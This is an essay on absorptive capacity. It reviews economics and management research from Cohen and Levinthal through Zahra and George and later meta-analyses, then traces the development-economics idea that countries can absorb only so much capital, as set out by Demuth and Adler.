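Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, accept that firms need research to learn but raise two objections to Cohen and Levinthal's formula. One is that the fraction a firm absorbs depends only on its own research and not on how much there is to absorb. In the example, the first firm used a quarter of the pool both when it was 40 and when it was 80, and with the same ten units of research it would also use a quarter of a pool of 4,000.

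Leahy and Neary's model allows for many possible formulas. One that they use as an illustration comes from Morton Kamien and Israel Zang:

usable outside knowledge = (1 − δ) × (own research)^δ × (outside pool)^(1 − δ)

The symbol δ (delta) stands for the difficulty of absorbing knowledge, from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). If δ is 0.5, a firm with 10 units of research and a pool of 40 can use 10 units of the pool, just as before. But when the pool doubles to 80, the firm can use only about 14, a gain of about 4 instead of 10, because its research has not grown with the pool. This seems more realistic, at least for large changes, since a laboratory with ten chemists is unlikely to get twice as much out of the literature because the literature has doubled.

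Leahy and Neary also object to Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder knowledge is to learn, the more an additional unit of research adds to a firm's capacity. They point out that this cannot hold at the extreme, because more research does not help when absorption is impossible. It also does not help when absorption is effortless, since the firm can already use everything. In Kamien and Zang's formula, if a firm and its only rival do equal amounts of research, an additional unit of research lets the firm use δ(1 − δ) more units of the rival's knowledge. That is a quarter of a unit when δ is 0.5, and nothing when δ is 0 or 1. The objection limits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that firms do more research when learning is harder, but it does not affect their central point about spillovers.

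Leahy and Neary also study how absorption affects the social return to research, defined as the cost savings to all firms in the industry, including the one that did the research. They show that as knowledge becomes harder to absorb, the social return falls relative to the private return, because rivals gain less from research they didn't do. With two equal firms, Kamien and Zang's formula and knowledge leaking freely, the social return is twice the private return when absorption is effortless, but only 1.2 times the private return when δ is 0.5.

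This weakens the argument for letting competitors pool their research in joint ventures. These ventures can correct for spillovers, because partners consider the benefits to each other, but they can also reduce competition. Sharing findings also doesn't guarantee that a partner can use them. In Leahy and Neary's model, if knowledge is hard enough to absorb, the public is better off when firms do research separately, even if a joint venture would share all its findings.

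Governments may still need to support research. As Aghion and Jaravel stress, Cohen and Levinthal showed that firms may do more research with spillovers than without them, but this can still be less than would be best for society. Aghion and Jaravel cite a study of American firms by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who put the social return to R&D at two to three times the private return. That study did not include absorptive capacity, and they expect that including it would raise the estimated social return, because research also helps firms learn. This is compatible with Leahy and Neary's result, which concerns the ratio between the two returns, not their size.

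### Evidence from productivity

Griffith and colleagues looked for the effects of absorptive capacity in productivity rather than in research budgets. They studied 13 manufacturing industries in 12 wealthy countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year, they identified the "frontier", the country that produced the most from a given amount of labor and capital, and measured how far behind the other countries were. In paper and printing, for example, the United States led for almost the whole period, while Japan started far behind and had closed about half the gap by 1990.

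If research helps only with invention, a given amount of it should raise productivity about equally wherever a country stands. If it also helps with learning, it should do more for countries that are behind, because they have more to learn from the leader. Griffith and colleagues therefore estimated:

return to research = direct effect + (learning effect × distance behind the frontier)

Both effects were positive and statistically significant under many methods. Education also helped countries invent and catch up, whereas trade made only a modest difference. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen concluded in the published version (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2004) that studies based on the United States may underestimate the return to R&D, because the United States was usually at the frontier, where it had no leader to learn from.

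This evidence fills part of the gap that Cohen and Levinthal left, because it connects research to growth and not just to spending. Griffith and colleagues also allowed for lasting differences between industries and countries, so their finding does not merely reflect that some industries do more research and grow faster. But they studied whole national industries, so they could not see which firms learned or what they learned, and had to infer learning from the pattern of catching up. A lagging country might also get more from research because it still has easier discoveries to make, even if its engineers make them without looking abroad.

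Research does not seem to help with every kind of outside technology. *The Two Disjointed Faces of R&D and the Productivity Gap in Europe* reports that a country's own R&D and the R&D embodied in the machinery it buys both help narrow productivity gaps, but neither makes the other more effective. This finding is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's theory, because they had ranked equipment suppliers as the source whose knowledge was easiest to use and had suggested that firms need less expertise of their own to adopt technology built into a machine. A firm that buys a better coating machine needs people who can run it, but they may not need to know why the coating works.

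## What did Zahra and George change, and has the concept held up?

By 2002, management scholars had written more than 200 papers on absorptive capacity without agreeing on what it was. Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*, complained that definitions and measures varied widely between studies. David Mowery and Joanne Oxley had used the phrase for the skills needed to adapt imported technology, and Linsu Kim for a general capacity to learn and solve problems. Some researchers measured it by a firm's R&D spending, while others counted its scientists or surveyed its managers. Two studies might therefore both report that absorptive capacity helps firms innovate even though they had examined different things.

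### Four capabilities in two halves

Zahra and George redefined absorptive capacity as "a set of organizational routines and processes" with which a firm acquires, assimilates, transforms and exploits knowledge. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as a monthly meeting at which engineers report on new patents. Cohen and Levinthal had also written about how a firm organizes itself, but Zahra and George moved the emphasis from what its people already know to its routines. On their account, two firms with equally expert staff can differ greatly in absorptive capacity, and a manager can improve it without hiring anyone. They call absorptive capacity a dynamic capability, a term strategy scholars use for a firm's ability to keep changing what it does as its markets change.

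The table applies the four capabilities to the battery manufacturer whose rival published a paper on a new coating. The last column lists measures Zahra and George suggested.

| Capability | What the firm does | At the battery manufacturer | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Identifies and obtains outside knowledge that matters to its operations | An engineer finds the rival's paper | R&D spending, years of experience in the R&D department |
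| Assimilation | Analyzes and understands it | The engineers work out why the coating makes cells last longer | Citations of other firms' patents and research |
| Transformation | Combines it with what the firm already knows | They design a version that suits the company's own cells | New product ideas, new research projects |
| Exploitation | Puts it to use in products and operations | The factory makes coated cells and the company sells them | Patents, new products, time taken to develop a product |

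Acquisition and assimilation together make up a firm's potential absorptive capacity, and transformation and exploitation make up its realized absorptive capacity.

The reason for the split is easiest to see in a firm that reads everything and ships nothing. Suppose that the manufacturer sends engineers to every conference and employs a team that can explain any competitor's chemistry. In one year it understands 50 outside findings that would improve its batteries, and uses two of them. A smaller competitor understands ten and uses five. Zahra and George describe this difference with a ratio that they call the efficiency factor:

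efficiency factor = realized absorptive capacity / potential absorptive capacity

The ratio is 0.04 for the manufacturer and 0.5 for its competitor. The manufacturer knows far more, but the competitor gets more out of what it knows, and Zahra and George think that profits come mainly from realized capacity. A firm still needs potential capacity to change course when the market does. *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity* (Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda, 2005) describes the danger of neglecting it, in which a firm profits for a while from what it already exploits and then cannot respond to change.

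The example works because it counts findings. Zahra and George give no unit for counting both halves of a real firm's capacity, so the ratio is more a way of thinking than something to calculate. The suggested measures also include patents and new products, which are forms of innovation, the very thing absorptive capacity is supposed to explain. If a researcher uses them to measure exploitation, finding that firms good at exploitation innovate more shows very little, because innovation is on both sides of the comparison.

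Zahra and George also added three conditions that affect the outcome of the process. Triggers are events that prompt a firm to look for outside knowledge, such as an internal crisis or a change in its market. Social integration mechanisms are anything that gets employees to share what they know, such as friendships between departments or a well-kept database. These mechanisms should raise the efficiency factor, because they connect the people who understand a finding with the people who could use it.

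The other condition is appropriability, the extent to which a firm can keep the profits from its knowledge instead of losing them to imitators. Cohen and Levinthal had used it to explain how much firms spend on R&D. Zahra and George moved it to the end of the process, where it affects how long an advantage lasts. If competitors can copy the coated cells within a month, the manufacturer gains little lasting advantage from exploiting the coating unless it finds some other protection, such as secrecy.

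### Did the new version lose something?

In *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization* (2007), Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin went back to Cohen and Levinthal's papers and concluded that Zahra and George had dropped one important ability and put another in the wrong place.

The missing ability was recognizing the value of outside knowledge, which comes first in Cohen and Levinthal's definition. Todorova and Durisin argue that firms often fail at this step. Managers find it especially hard to see the value of knowledge that does not help with what their main customers currently want. If the carmakers that buy the manufacturer's batteries never ask about solid-state cells, its managers will probably think research on those cells is unimportant.

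Zahra and George's first capability does include identifying knowledge as well as obtaining it. But they describe this knowledge as critical to the firm's operations, and in the hard cases nobody at the firm can yet tell whether it is. Southern, the invented firm that closed its solid-state team, could have obtained the reports of both crucial experiments for the price of a journal subscription, but nobody there would have known that they mattered. Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout makes little sense without the ability to judge value, so Todorova and Durisin were right to want that ability restored.

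Todorova and Durisin also argue that transformation cannot come after assimilation, because a firm needs it only when assimilation fails. In their account, a firm assimilates new knowledge when the knowledge fits the way its people already think. Transformation means changing how they think when it does not fit. For example, an engineer who has always thought of a battery as two electrodes in a liquid may have to give up some assumptions before a paper on solid electrolytes makes sense. The psychologist Jean Piaget made a similar distinction in his work on how children learn.

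That seems a better account of how people come to understand unfamiliar ideas, and it agrees with the evidence that prior knowledge can hinder learning when it conflicts with new material. But it does not show that Zahra and George's step is unnecessary. By transformation they meant combining new knowledge with old. The manufacturer's engineers may understand the rival's coating perfectly and still need a year to design a version for their own cells. That work comes after understanding and does not require them to rethink what a battery is. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "transformation", which the two pairs of scholars used for different activities that both occur.

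Todorova and Durisin also conclude that if transformation belongs beside assimilation, it is part of potential absorptive capacity, and realized absorptive capacity is just a new name for exploitation. They add that potential capacity cannot give a firm an advantage unless the firm also realizes it, so researchers who study how firms create value cannot usefully separate potential from realized capacity.

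This last step does not follow, because it is still useful to know which half is failing. The manufacturer that understood 50 findings and used two should look at what happens between its laboratory and its factory. A firm that understood three findings and used all of them should probably hire some scientists. Todorova and Durisin do show that the boundary between the halves is in doubt. Only a simpler contrast between understanding outside knowledge and using it survives, and Cohen and Levinthal's definition already contained that.

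### What builds each half

Jansen and colleagues had already tried to measure the four capabilities. In 2002 they sent a questionnaire to the managers of 769 units of a large European financial services firm, all in one country, and 462 replied. The average unit had 33 employees. Managers used a seven-point scale to say how far they agreed with 21 statements about how their unit handled outside knowledge, and they also described how the unit was organized.

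A statistical model with four separate capabilities fitted the answers better than models that combined them. This supports Zahra and George's list of four, but not their grouping into two. It shows only that managers responded differently to the four sets of statements. A questionnaire filled in once cannot show whether transformation follows assimilation or replaces it.

Jansen and colleagues then examined which features of a unit were associated with each capability, after controlling for factors such as the unit's size, age and past performance. In the table, a plus sign means units with more of the feature scored higher on the capability, a minus sign means they scored lower, and a zero means there was no statistically significant relationship.

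| Feature of the unit | Acquisition | Assimilation | Transformation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison staff, task forces and teams that link departments | + | + | + | 0 |
| Employees' participation in decisions | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Job rotation | + | + | + | 0 |
| Written rules and procedures | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Repetitive, predictable tasks | − | − | − | 0 |
| Dense contacts among colleagues | 0 | + | + | + |
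| Shared induction of newcomers, with experienced colleagues as guides | 0 | 0 | + | + |

Jansen and colleagues conclude that coordination between departments mainly builds potential capacity, while close social ties mainly build realized capacity. The second claim is well supported, since contacts and induction together explained more than three times as much of the variation in transformation as participation, job rotation and links between departments did.

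The pattern also bears on the dispute with Todorova and Durisin, who wrote two years later. If the two halves were natural groups, transformation should resemble exploitation, but it matches exploitation in three of the seven rows and acquisition in four. Exploitation looks like the odd one out, which roughly fits Todorova and Durisin's argument, although the rows for written rules and induction support Zahra and George's grouping. A zero in the table may hide an effect too small for the study to detect.

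The results are practical for a firm that takes in a lot of knowledge but doesn't turn it into products. Job rotation, which Cohen and Levinthal had admired in Japanese companies, was associated with finding, understanding and recombining knowledge, but not with using it. Written procedures were associated with use, perhaps because people who were not involved in a discovery can learn from them what to do differently. Links between departments had a limit, beyond which more of them were associated with less recombining of knowledge.

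The study also complicates the idea that a close group stops listening to outsiders. Jansen and colleagues expected dense contacts within a unit to reduce both acquisition and assimilation. They found no effect on acquisition, and units with denser contacts were better at assimilation. Perhaps people who talk a lot with their colleagues help each other make sense of what they hear from outside. But a test of the not-invented-here syndrome would need to follow groups for years, and this study did not.

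All of this evidence comes from one firm at one time, and mostly from managers' opinions of their own units. Cause and effect could easily run the other way, since units that are good at using new ideas may then write procedures for them. Jansen and colleagues also questioned other people in 71 of the units, whose answers agreed fairly well with the managers'. They then used company records to count how many services related to employee benefits, a new line of business at the time, each unit's clients had bought. These purchases, which did not depend on anyone's opinion, correlated modestly with the four capabilities (0.13 to 0.23).

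A preliminary analysis of the units' financial results gives some support to treating the two halves separately. In fast-changing markets, units with stronger acquisition and assimilation tended to perform better, while those with stronger exploitation tended to perform worse, possibly because they put a lot of effort into products that soon became obsolete. If that result holds elsewhere, potential and realized capacity can have opposite effects on performance, which researchers would miss if they measured only the total.

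Andrea Fosfuri and Josep Tribó (2008) studied a much more varied group of 2,464 innovative Spanish firms. Firms had more potential absorptive capacity if they cooperated with others on R&D, bought outside knowledge and had experience searching for it. Firms with more of this capacity also did better at innovation, especially where knowledge flowed well inside the firm, as Zahra and George's argument about social integration predicts.

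But integration does not always seem to help. *The Pandora's box of social integration mechanisms* tested the argument on 92 organizations that had bid to supply a US university. It found a negative relationship for cross-functional teams, which Jansen and colleagues had linked to three of the four capabilities. Both studies took measurements only once, and bidders for university contracts differ from bank branches in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results conflict.

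Questionnaires are also a poor way to show why a firm fails to use something it understands. Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective*, instead followed a few organizations for several years. One was a British Internet company with about 200 employees that bought ten struggling competitors. The first four purchases brought equipment and customers but almost no staff, and caused no trouble. The fifth company, which the study calls Wizard, turned out to be better than its buyer at selling to existing customers.

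The buyer's training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's methods, but its sales manager, who believed in hiring ambitious salespeople to hunt for new customers, did not. Senior managers backed the training manager and merged the sales and customer service teams. The sales manager left along with several salespeople, and within a year the training manager had left too.

Neither manager seems to have misunderstood Wizard's methods. They disagreed because adopting the methods would change who mattered in the company. Zahra and George's model barely accounts for this, since social integration sounds like getting people to talk, and these two had talked. Todorova and Durisin had already argued that the model should include power, and the case supports them.

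### Surveys and spending records give different answers

George returned to the subject 16 years later in *The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018), which combined 241 studies to find out what absorptive capacity is associated with. Some of these studies asked managers about it. Others used archival proxies, which are figures from records that stand in for something hard to observe. The most common proxy was R&D intensity, or R&D spending as a share of sales.

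| Measure of absorptive capacity | Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Innovation | 0.476 |
| Survey | Financial performance, as managers perceive it | 0.364 |
| Survey | Financial performance, from accounts | 0.171 |
| Archival proxy | Innovation | 0.135 |
| Archival proxy, only studies that followed firms over time | Innovation | 0.041 |
| Archival proxy | Financial performance, from accounts | −0.005 |

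Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other statistically accounts for. Absorptive capacity accounts for about 23% of the variation in innovation when researchers ask managers about it, but about 2% when they use R&D spending as the measure. Where firms had supplied both measures, the average correlation between the two was only 0.185, which is too low to trust both as measures of absorptive capacity.

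Zou and colleagues suggest that R&D intensity misses much of what absorptive capacity involves, which is surely part of the explanation. A firm can spend heavily on a laboratory whose staff never speak to the factory workers. R&D intensity would not show this problem, but researchers can at least ask about it in a survey.

The other likely explanation is bias in the surveys. When the same manager rates both a firm's ability to learn and its success at innovation, an optimist will score both higher than a pessimist would, so the two will correlate even if the ability has no effect. The results for financial performance are a rough check on this. When researchers relied on managers' views of performance, the correlation with surveyed absorptive capacity was 0.364. When they used the accounts, it was 0.171. Bias may not explain the whole drop, since accounts and impressions measure somewhat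 different things. But the lower correlation is still clearly above zero, which suggests that managers know something about their firms that R&D spending does not reveal.

Archival proxies have a weakness of their own. Firms that spend more on R&D should innovate more even if they absorb nothing, so the figure of 0.135 cannot be credited to absorption alone. Cohen and Levinthal's test also tried to explain R&D intensity, whereas later researchers used it to measure a firm's absorptive capacity, even though Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms with equal research budgets could differ greatly in capacity.

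*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (2018), another review that combined earlier results, helps explain the disagreement. It separates what a firm invests in learning, what it already knows, and the procedures by which knowledge spreads inside it. R&D intensity measures the investment, while questions like those of Jansen and colleagues are mostly about procedures. On this view, there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree closely, and little reason to average them or to call both absorptive capacity without further explanation.

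### What the combined studies say about the theory

The 241 studies also allow a rough test of Cohen and Levinthal's view that absorptive capacity is cumulative, which suggests that older firms should have more of it. Zou and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.040 with age and −0.004 with size, though the correlation with size was slightly positive among small firms and slightly negative among larger ones. They attribute the negative correlations to the rigid habits and poor coordination of old and large companies. But all these correlations are so close to zero that a firm's age and size are almost no help in predicting its absorptive capacity, at least as researchers have measured it.

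That counts slightly against the cumulative argument but doesn't refute it, because a firm can be 80 years old and have neglected research for the last 20. Cohen and Levinthal would expect such a firm to be locked out. A fair test would compare firms by how long they have kept investing in a particular field.

Zahra and George's claim that knowledge must be put to use before it pays has held up better. In the combined data, firms with more absorptive capacity had slightly better financial performance, with a coefficient of 0.127 (on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match). When Zou and colleagues allowed for how much firms innovated and how much knowledge they received from other firms, the coefficient fell to 0.005. Absorptive capacity therefore seems to improve financial performance only through innovation and knowledge transfer, as one would expect if firms earn nothing from knowledge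 they don't use. However, the calculation pools surveys with archival proxies and takes two of its correlations from a different review. It also cannot show which came first, since a profitable firm can afford both more research and more new products.

The evidence on social integration comes from 22 studies. Absorptive capacity was more strongly linked to innovation in the studies where firms reported more social integration, as Zahra and George would predict. But this finding compares the average scores of whole studies, which may have differed in many other ways.

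The results also suggest that absorptive capacity helps less with radical innovations than with small improvements, which would fit the idea that firms learn best about things close to what they know. But the difference shrank as Zou and colleagues accounted for more features of the studies, and it was no longer statistically significant in the fullest versions of the analysis.

Later reviewers have not settled what the concept consists of. Maldonado, Salaiz and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Stock of the Absorptive Capacity Construct and its Dimensions*, compared studies that treated it as one thing, as two halves or as a longer list of capabilities. All three approaches were still in use. Bouguerra et al. (2020) kept Zahra and George's two halves and assumed that different conditions drive each. *A critical analysis of absorptive capacity research* found the subject "shrouded in conceptual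 and empirical confusion", much as Zahra and George had in 2002.

In one of the newest reviews, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment*, Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have largely overlooked how the knowledge around a firm affects what it can do with its absorptive capacity. This omission is strange because the literature descends from Cohen and Levinthal, whose 1989 model already included the pool of outside knowledge.

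### How a theory became a phrase

In *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) argued that so many papers had left such basic questions open because of the way scholars used the concept. They analyzed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had reified absorptive capacity, treating it as a solid thing whose nature needs no further discussion, and that this had stifled work on it.

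Easterby-Smith and colleagues report that only 64 of the 289 papers discussed the concept fully, and just four made a significant attempt to extend it. Hundreds of scholars cited Cohen and Levinthal, but most of the papers did not cite any of the others, so the scholars had little chance to notice that they were using the phrase differently.

These counts need careful reading, because passing references are common in every field and a paper on joint ventures may need only one sentence on absorptive capacity. Four extensions in about 15 years is not obviously a small number for a single idea, particularly if one was as ambitious as Zahra and George's. The more serious finding is that the papers did not build on one another. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) had reached much the same conclusion in *Absorptive Capacity: Antecedents, Models and Outcomes*, observing that publications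 on the subject were multiplying faster than knowledge about it.

Lane and colleagues also objected that researchers associated absorptive capacity almost entirely with R&D. But Cohen and Levinthal's argument applies equally to a firm that learns a better way to manage a warehouse. Easterby-Smith and colleagues agreed but explained the lack of progress differently. They pointed out that nearly all the research was quantitative, and that statistical methods are better at testing a theory than at suggesting how to improve it. For example, a questionnaire about job rotation would not have revealed the quarrel over Wizard's sales methods.

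Both explanations have some merit. Zahra and George had redefined absorptive capacity as a set of routines, which should have led researchers to observe those routines inside firms. But that is much harder than downloading data on R&D spending, and almost a decade later *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* still described the routines as a black box, with very few exceptions.

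The looseness was apparent even earlier. For their 2002 conference paper, *A Thematic Analysis and Critical Assessment of Absorptive Capacity Research*, Lane, Koka and Pathak examined 189 papers. They found that scholars no longer acknowledged the assumptions behind the concept, let alone questioned them, and increasingly used it as a "convenient catch-all-phrase" for anything in a firm to do with acquiring or integrating knowledge.

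So the term was already imprecise by the time people in philanthropy used it. Management scholars had been using it loosely for years in leading journals, often while citing Cohen and Levinthal. Someone who picked it up from that literature could easily have come away with little more than a general sense of how much an organization can take in. But even the vaguest management usage was about knowledge, so this looseness does not explain how people came to say that an organization absorbs money.

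## Where does the talk of absorbing money come from?

About forty years before Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, people were already saying that a country could absorb only so much money. Demuth (1949), a World Bank official, told a United Nations commission for Latin America that the most striking lesson of the Bank's first three years was how little capital its poorer members could quickly put to productive use. The Bank had lent about $650 million to eight countries. It had, or could easily raise, enough money for every sound project that would be ready in the next few years and suited a foreign loan, but governments had brought it surprisingly few.

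Demuth gave the example of a small country that wanted to divert a river to irrigate a desert and generate some power. Before a lender could usefully fund the project, engineers had to design the works, and somebody had to find out who would buy the power and the crops, what the equipment would cost and whether another project would do more good. The country also needed an organization to carry out the plan and competent people to manage it. All this takes time anywhere, but it took longer in poor countries, which had fewer skilled people and less economic data.

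Demuth had a reason to stress the borrowers' limits, since he was explaining why the Bank had not lent more for development. A government whose project the Bank had turned down might have blamed the Bank's standards instead. But Demuth's account of what a project needs before it can use money does not depend on who was to blame for the shortage. That September, the Bank's new president, Eugene Black, also spoke of poorer countries' capacity to absorb loans in his *Address Presenting the Fourth Annual Report*.

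### From a lender's complaint to an economists' term

Millikan and Rostow (1957), in *A proposal*, a book on American foreign policy, used the idea to argue for generosity. According to a summary by the economist Charles Kindleberger, they wanted rich countries to offer poor ones as much capital as they could absorb, meaning as much as they could use productively with reasonable assurance. They used absorption to set how much to give, whereas Demuth had used it to explain why a lender lent so little.

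Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, one of their collaborators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the phrase in a 1961 article on international aid. In 1958, the Yugoslav economist Branko Horvat had published an article on the best rate of investment, which economists count as part of the same literature. Horvat (1972), in *A Model of Maximal Economic Growth*, wrote of the limited absorptive capacity "of any economy", so he did not think the limit applied only to poor countries.

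By the mid-1960s the phrase "absorptive capacity" was common, but no one had defined it clearly. In 1964 the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, brought together economists from the World Bank, the American aid agency and the Inter-American Development Bank to discuss it. They decided that someone should first work out what it meant. John Adler, who directed the World Bank's Economic Development Institute, volunteered and wrote *Absorptive Capacity: The Concept and Its Determinants* (Adler 1965).

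In the foreword, the president of Brookings complained that the phrase "means different things to different people". Some meant all the capital a country could use productively, some only foreign capital, and some foreign aid, including expert advice and training. They also differed on the time span and on what counted as productive. Policymakers drew opposite conclusions, as AI safety donors do now. Some thought poor countries could use far more than donors offered and wanted larger aid programs, while others saw few good projects and concluded that donors already offered too much.

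### A schedule instead of a ceiling

Adler described a country's absorptive capacity as a schedule that pairs each amount of investment with the return expected on the last part of it. He took the idea from John Maynard Keynes, who had described investment in general this way. As investment rises, there is normally still something left to invest in, but it earns less. People often talk as if a country could absorb only a fixed amount of capital. Adler thought this very unlikely, because it would mean that no investment beyond that amount would earn anything.

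The schedule gives a single number only once somebody chooses a cut-off rate, the lowest return worth accepting. Suppose a country could invest $30 million in three tranches of $10 million, starting with the best projects. The tranches return 12%, 8% and 4% a year.

| Cut-off rate | Tranches worth funding | Absorptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The first | $10 million |
| 6% | The first two | $20 million |
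| 3% | All three | $30 million |

Two economists who agree on every project can still disagree by $10 million about the country's capacity because one requires a 6% return and the other 3%.

The last $10 million earns 4%, below the cut-off of 6%, and would do better in a country that still had projects returning 6%. A donor who looked only at the average return would miss this. The three tranches together earn $2.4 million a year on $30 million, or 8%, so the donor would conclude that the country could absorb all of it.

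The returns in the schedule are returns to everyone in the country, including people who pay nothing. A free highway earns its owner no money, but it saves drivers time and makes nearby land more valuable, and an economist should count both.

Adler expected the schedule to start higher in poor countries than in rich ones and then fall more steeply. He had some evidence for the high start. Simon Kuznets had judged that capital probably earned at least twice as much in poor countries, perhaps 14% against 7%, and moneylenders in India charged between 23% and 94%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a moneylender's rate includes a charge for the risk that the borrower never repays, and the return on existing factories is a poor guide to the return on the next one. Adler offered no comparable figures for the steep fall and relied mainly on the scarcity of good projects, which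 lenders like Demuth had already reported.

Even the returns are forecasts. People who promote a project tend to play down what could go wrong, while lenders may be too cautious because they are unused to the uncertainties of a poor country. Returns also depend heavily on how fast the economy grows. A power station that looks wasteful if national income grows by 4% a year may look sound at 7%, since demand will reach its full output sooner. Adler thought this uncertainty was probably the main reason experts disagreed so widely about how much poor countries could absorb.

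### Who chooses the cut-off rate?

A donor can make a country's capacity look larger by accepting lower returns, and in 1964 the American aid agency was close to doing so. Under its manual for water projects, staff were to apply an interest rate of 3.5% to costs paid in dollars and local rates to costs paid locally, or 6% if they could not work out the local rates. This apparently allowed American money to earn less than the country's own money. In the example, an official who needed only a 3.5% return would fund the third tranche, which a local investor who needed 6% would refuse.

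Adler thought this made economic sense only if the country had no better project available and could not quickly get the skills or managers it was short of. The project would also have to produce them when nothing else, such as hiring foreign experts, could. He considered this combination exceptional. If a project will train people and earn more later, a calculation over its whole life will show that, so the donor does not need a lower standard.

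He did not object to gifts meant to relieve poverty or unemployment. But a donor who gives for those reasons should not claim to have found a productive investment.

People also excuse low returns by saying that a project has wider benefits that nobody can measure. Some projects do, but Adler distrusted this excuse. He compared it to taking money out of a savings account to bet on horses and justifying the bet by saying that even if the saver loses, some other bettor will benefit.

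He also thought a poor country might need a higher cut-off rate than a rich one, because it has less capital to spare. When capital is scarce, putting it into a project that returns 4% leaves a better project without funding. A higher rate for poor countries runs against the intuition that donors should be less demanding where needs are greater.

### What capital needs beside it

Adler's full definition of absorptive capacity is the investment a country can make at an acceptable return "with the supply of co-operant factors considered as given". Co-operant factors are what else an investment needs to be productive. More money for a textile mill buys looms that sit idle unless the mill also has workers who can run them, a manager who can deal with a broken machine, and a road to the port.

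Adler grouped the limits under five headings and asked which of them foreign advice and training could relieve.

| What is lacking | An example | Can outside help relieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody has measured the river's flow or the quality of the soil | Yes, but collecting data takes time |
| Skills | Too few people can prepare projects, build them or run the machines | Yes, through training and foreign firms, though small projects cannot afford the firms |
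| Management experience | A civil servant with technical ability but no business experience runs a state enterprise | Partly, since large enterprises can hire foreign managers |
| Good institutions | Permits take years, or riots frighten investors away | Only slowly, and for a whole sector or country at a time |
| Suitable customs and attitudes | Workers resist the fixed hours of factory life | No, these change only as the country develops |

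The last row is the least convincing. Adler offered no evidence for it, and workers who resist factory hours may just be badly paid. The second row is more interesting, because Adler observed that people who could prepare and judge investment projects were scarce in rich countries too. He thought more of them might need to be trained on both sides. The lenders therefore had some of the same shortage they complained about, much as grantmakers do today.

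Suppose the third tranche in the example earns only 4% because the country has too few engineers to supervise the work properly. Training more of them would cost $1 million and raise the tranche's return to 8%. The country would then earn $800,000 a year on $11 million, or about 7.3%, and its capacity at a cut-off of 6% would rise from $20 million to $30 million of projects. The low return is thus a reason to spend on training engineers before more construction. For the same reason, Adler saw little use in policies to raise absorptive capacity in general. An adviser has to find out what is lacking in each case, since training engineers will not help a project that is waiting for a permit.

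Money can sometimes buy the missing factors. Adler thought that an uninhabited part of the Sahara, with no engineers, managers or roads, might have unlimited capacity for investment in oil, as long as the oil companies could bring in everything they needed. A country's capacity falls if it has few managers and its government keeps out foreign ones. More foreign money can therefore increase absorptive capacity as well as use it up, at least if the country may choose which people and imports to spend it on. A donor who pays only for foreign machinery leaves the country to find the rest of the cost, and may then conclude that the country cannot absorb much.

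### How long does the country have?

A country can train engineers and reform its permits, so its capacity to absorb money depends on how much time it has. In the short run it can use only people and facilities that are idle or underused. Over three or four years it can find and prepare others, and over longer periods it can educate more people.

Adler noticed that this division ignores the time that investment takes, and suggested a more practical one. Short-run capacity consists of projects that are ready to start, because engineers have designed them and economists have checked that they are worthwhile. Medium-run capacity consists of projects that look promising but lack detailed designs, or that engineers think possible but economists have not yet examined. A lender could count both kinds of project by going through its files. Long-run capacity is much harder to estimate, because it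 depends on how the whole economy develops.

Capacity can also shrink. Adler gave political disturbances and declining administration as possible causes, and thought it might have shrunk in some former French territories in Africa.

In his entry on absorptive capacity in *The New Palgrave*, a dictionary of economics, Eckaus makes speed part of the definition. He writes that the productivity of new investment declines as the rate of investment rises. If the country in the example spends its $30 million in one year, three building sites compete for the same engineers. If it spends $10 million a year for three years, the engineers can move from one site to the next, and the last project may earn well over 4%. So a country that cannot absorb $30 million this year might be able to absorb it over three years.

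### When more money earns a higher return

Returns do not always fall as investment rises, because some projects are worth little until another is built. Adler's example was the Volta project, a hydroelectric dam in Ghana. A dam is hard to build in small stages, and it earns a good return only if customers use a lot of its power right away. An aluminum industry could provide that demand.

Suppose the third tranche is a $10 million dam that returns 4% on its own, or $400,000 a year, because few people nearby can buy the power. A smelter would cost another $10 million, and together the two would earn $1.6 million a year, or 8% of $20 million. With a cut-off of 6%, an adviser who assesses the dam alone puts the country's capacity at $20 million. An adviser who counts the dam and smelter as one project puts it at $40 million, although the country and the cut-off are the same.

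The same thing happens on a smaller scale with irrigation. A water authority might charge farmers just enough to earn 6% on its canals, but the true return is the value of the extra crops, minus the farmers' spending and labor to grow them. An economist should stop tracing benefits at some point, though. Steel sells on an open market at a price that already reflects what buyers think it is worth, so there is no need to study every car factory and razor-blade maker that uses it.

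Investment can be credited with gains that did not require it. Consultants in several countries had proposed to modernize railways by buying new rolling stock, closing unprofitable branch lines and dismissing idle staff, and they counted all the savings as a return on the investment. Adler pointed out that the savings from closing an empty line are not a return on new locomotives if the railway could have closed the line without buying them.

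Rosenstein-Rodan's theory of development had called for a "big push", in which a country starts many industries at once so that each provides customers for the others. A shoe factory built alone cannot sell all its shoes to its own workers, but the workers of a hundred new factories can buy one another's products. Adler accepted the principle but doubted how far it could go, because a hundred factories also need a hundred competent managers, and many poor countries could not find them quickly. Joint planning could raise capacity for a small group of projects, but a big push would soon run short of people.

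### Why past spending is a poor guide

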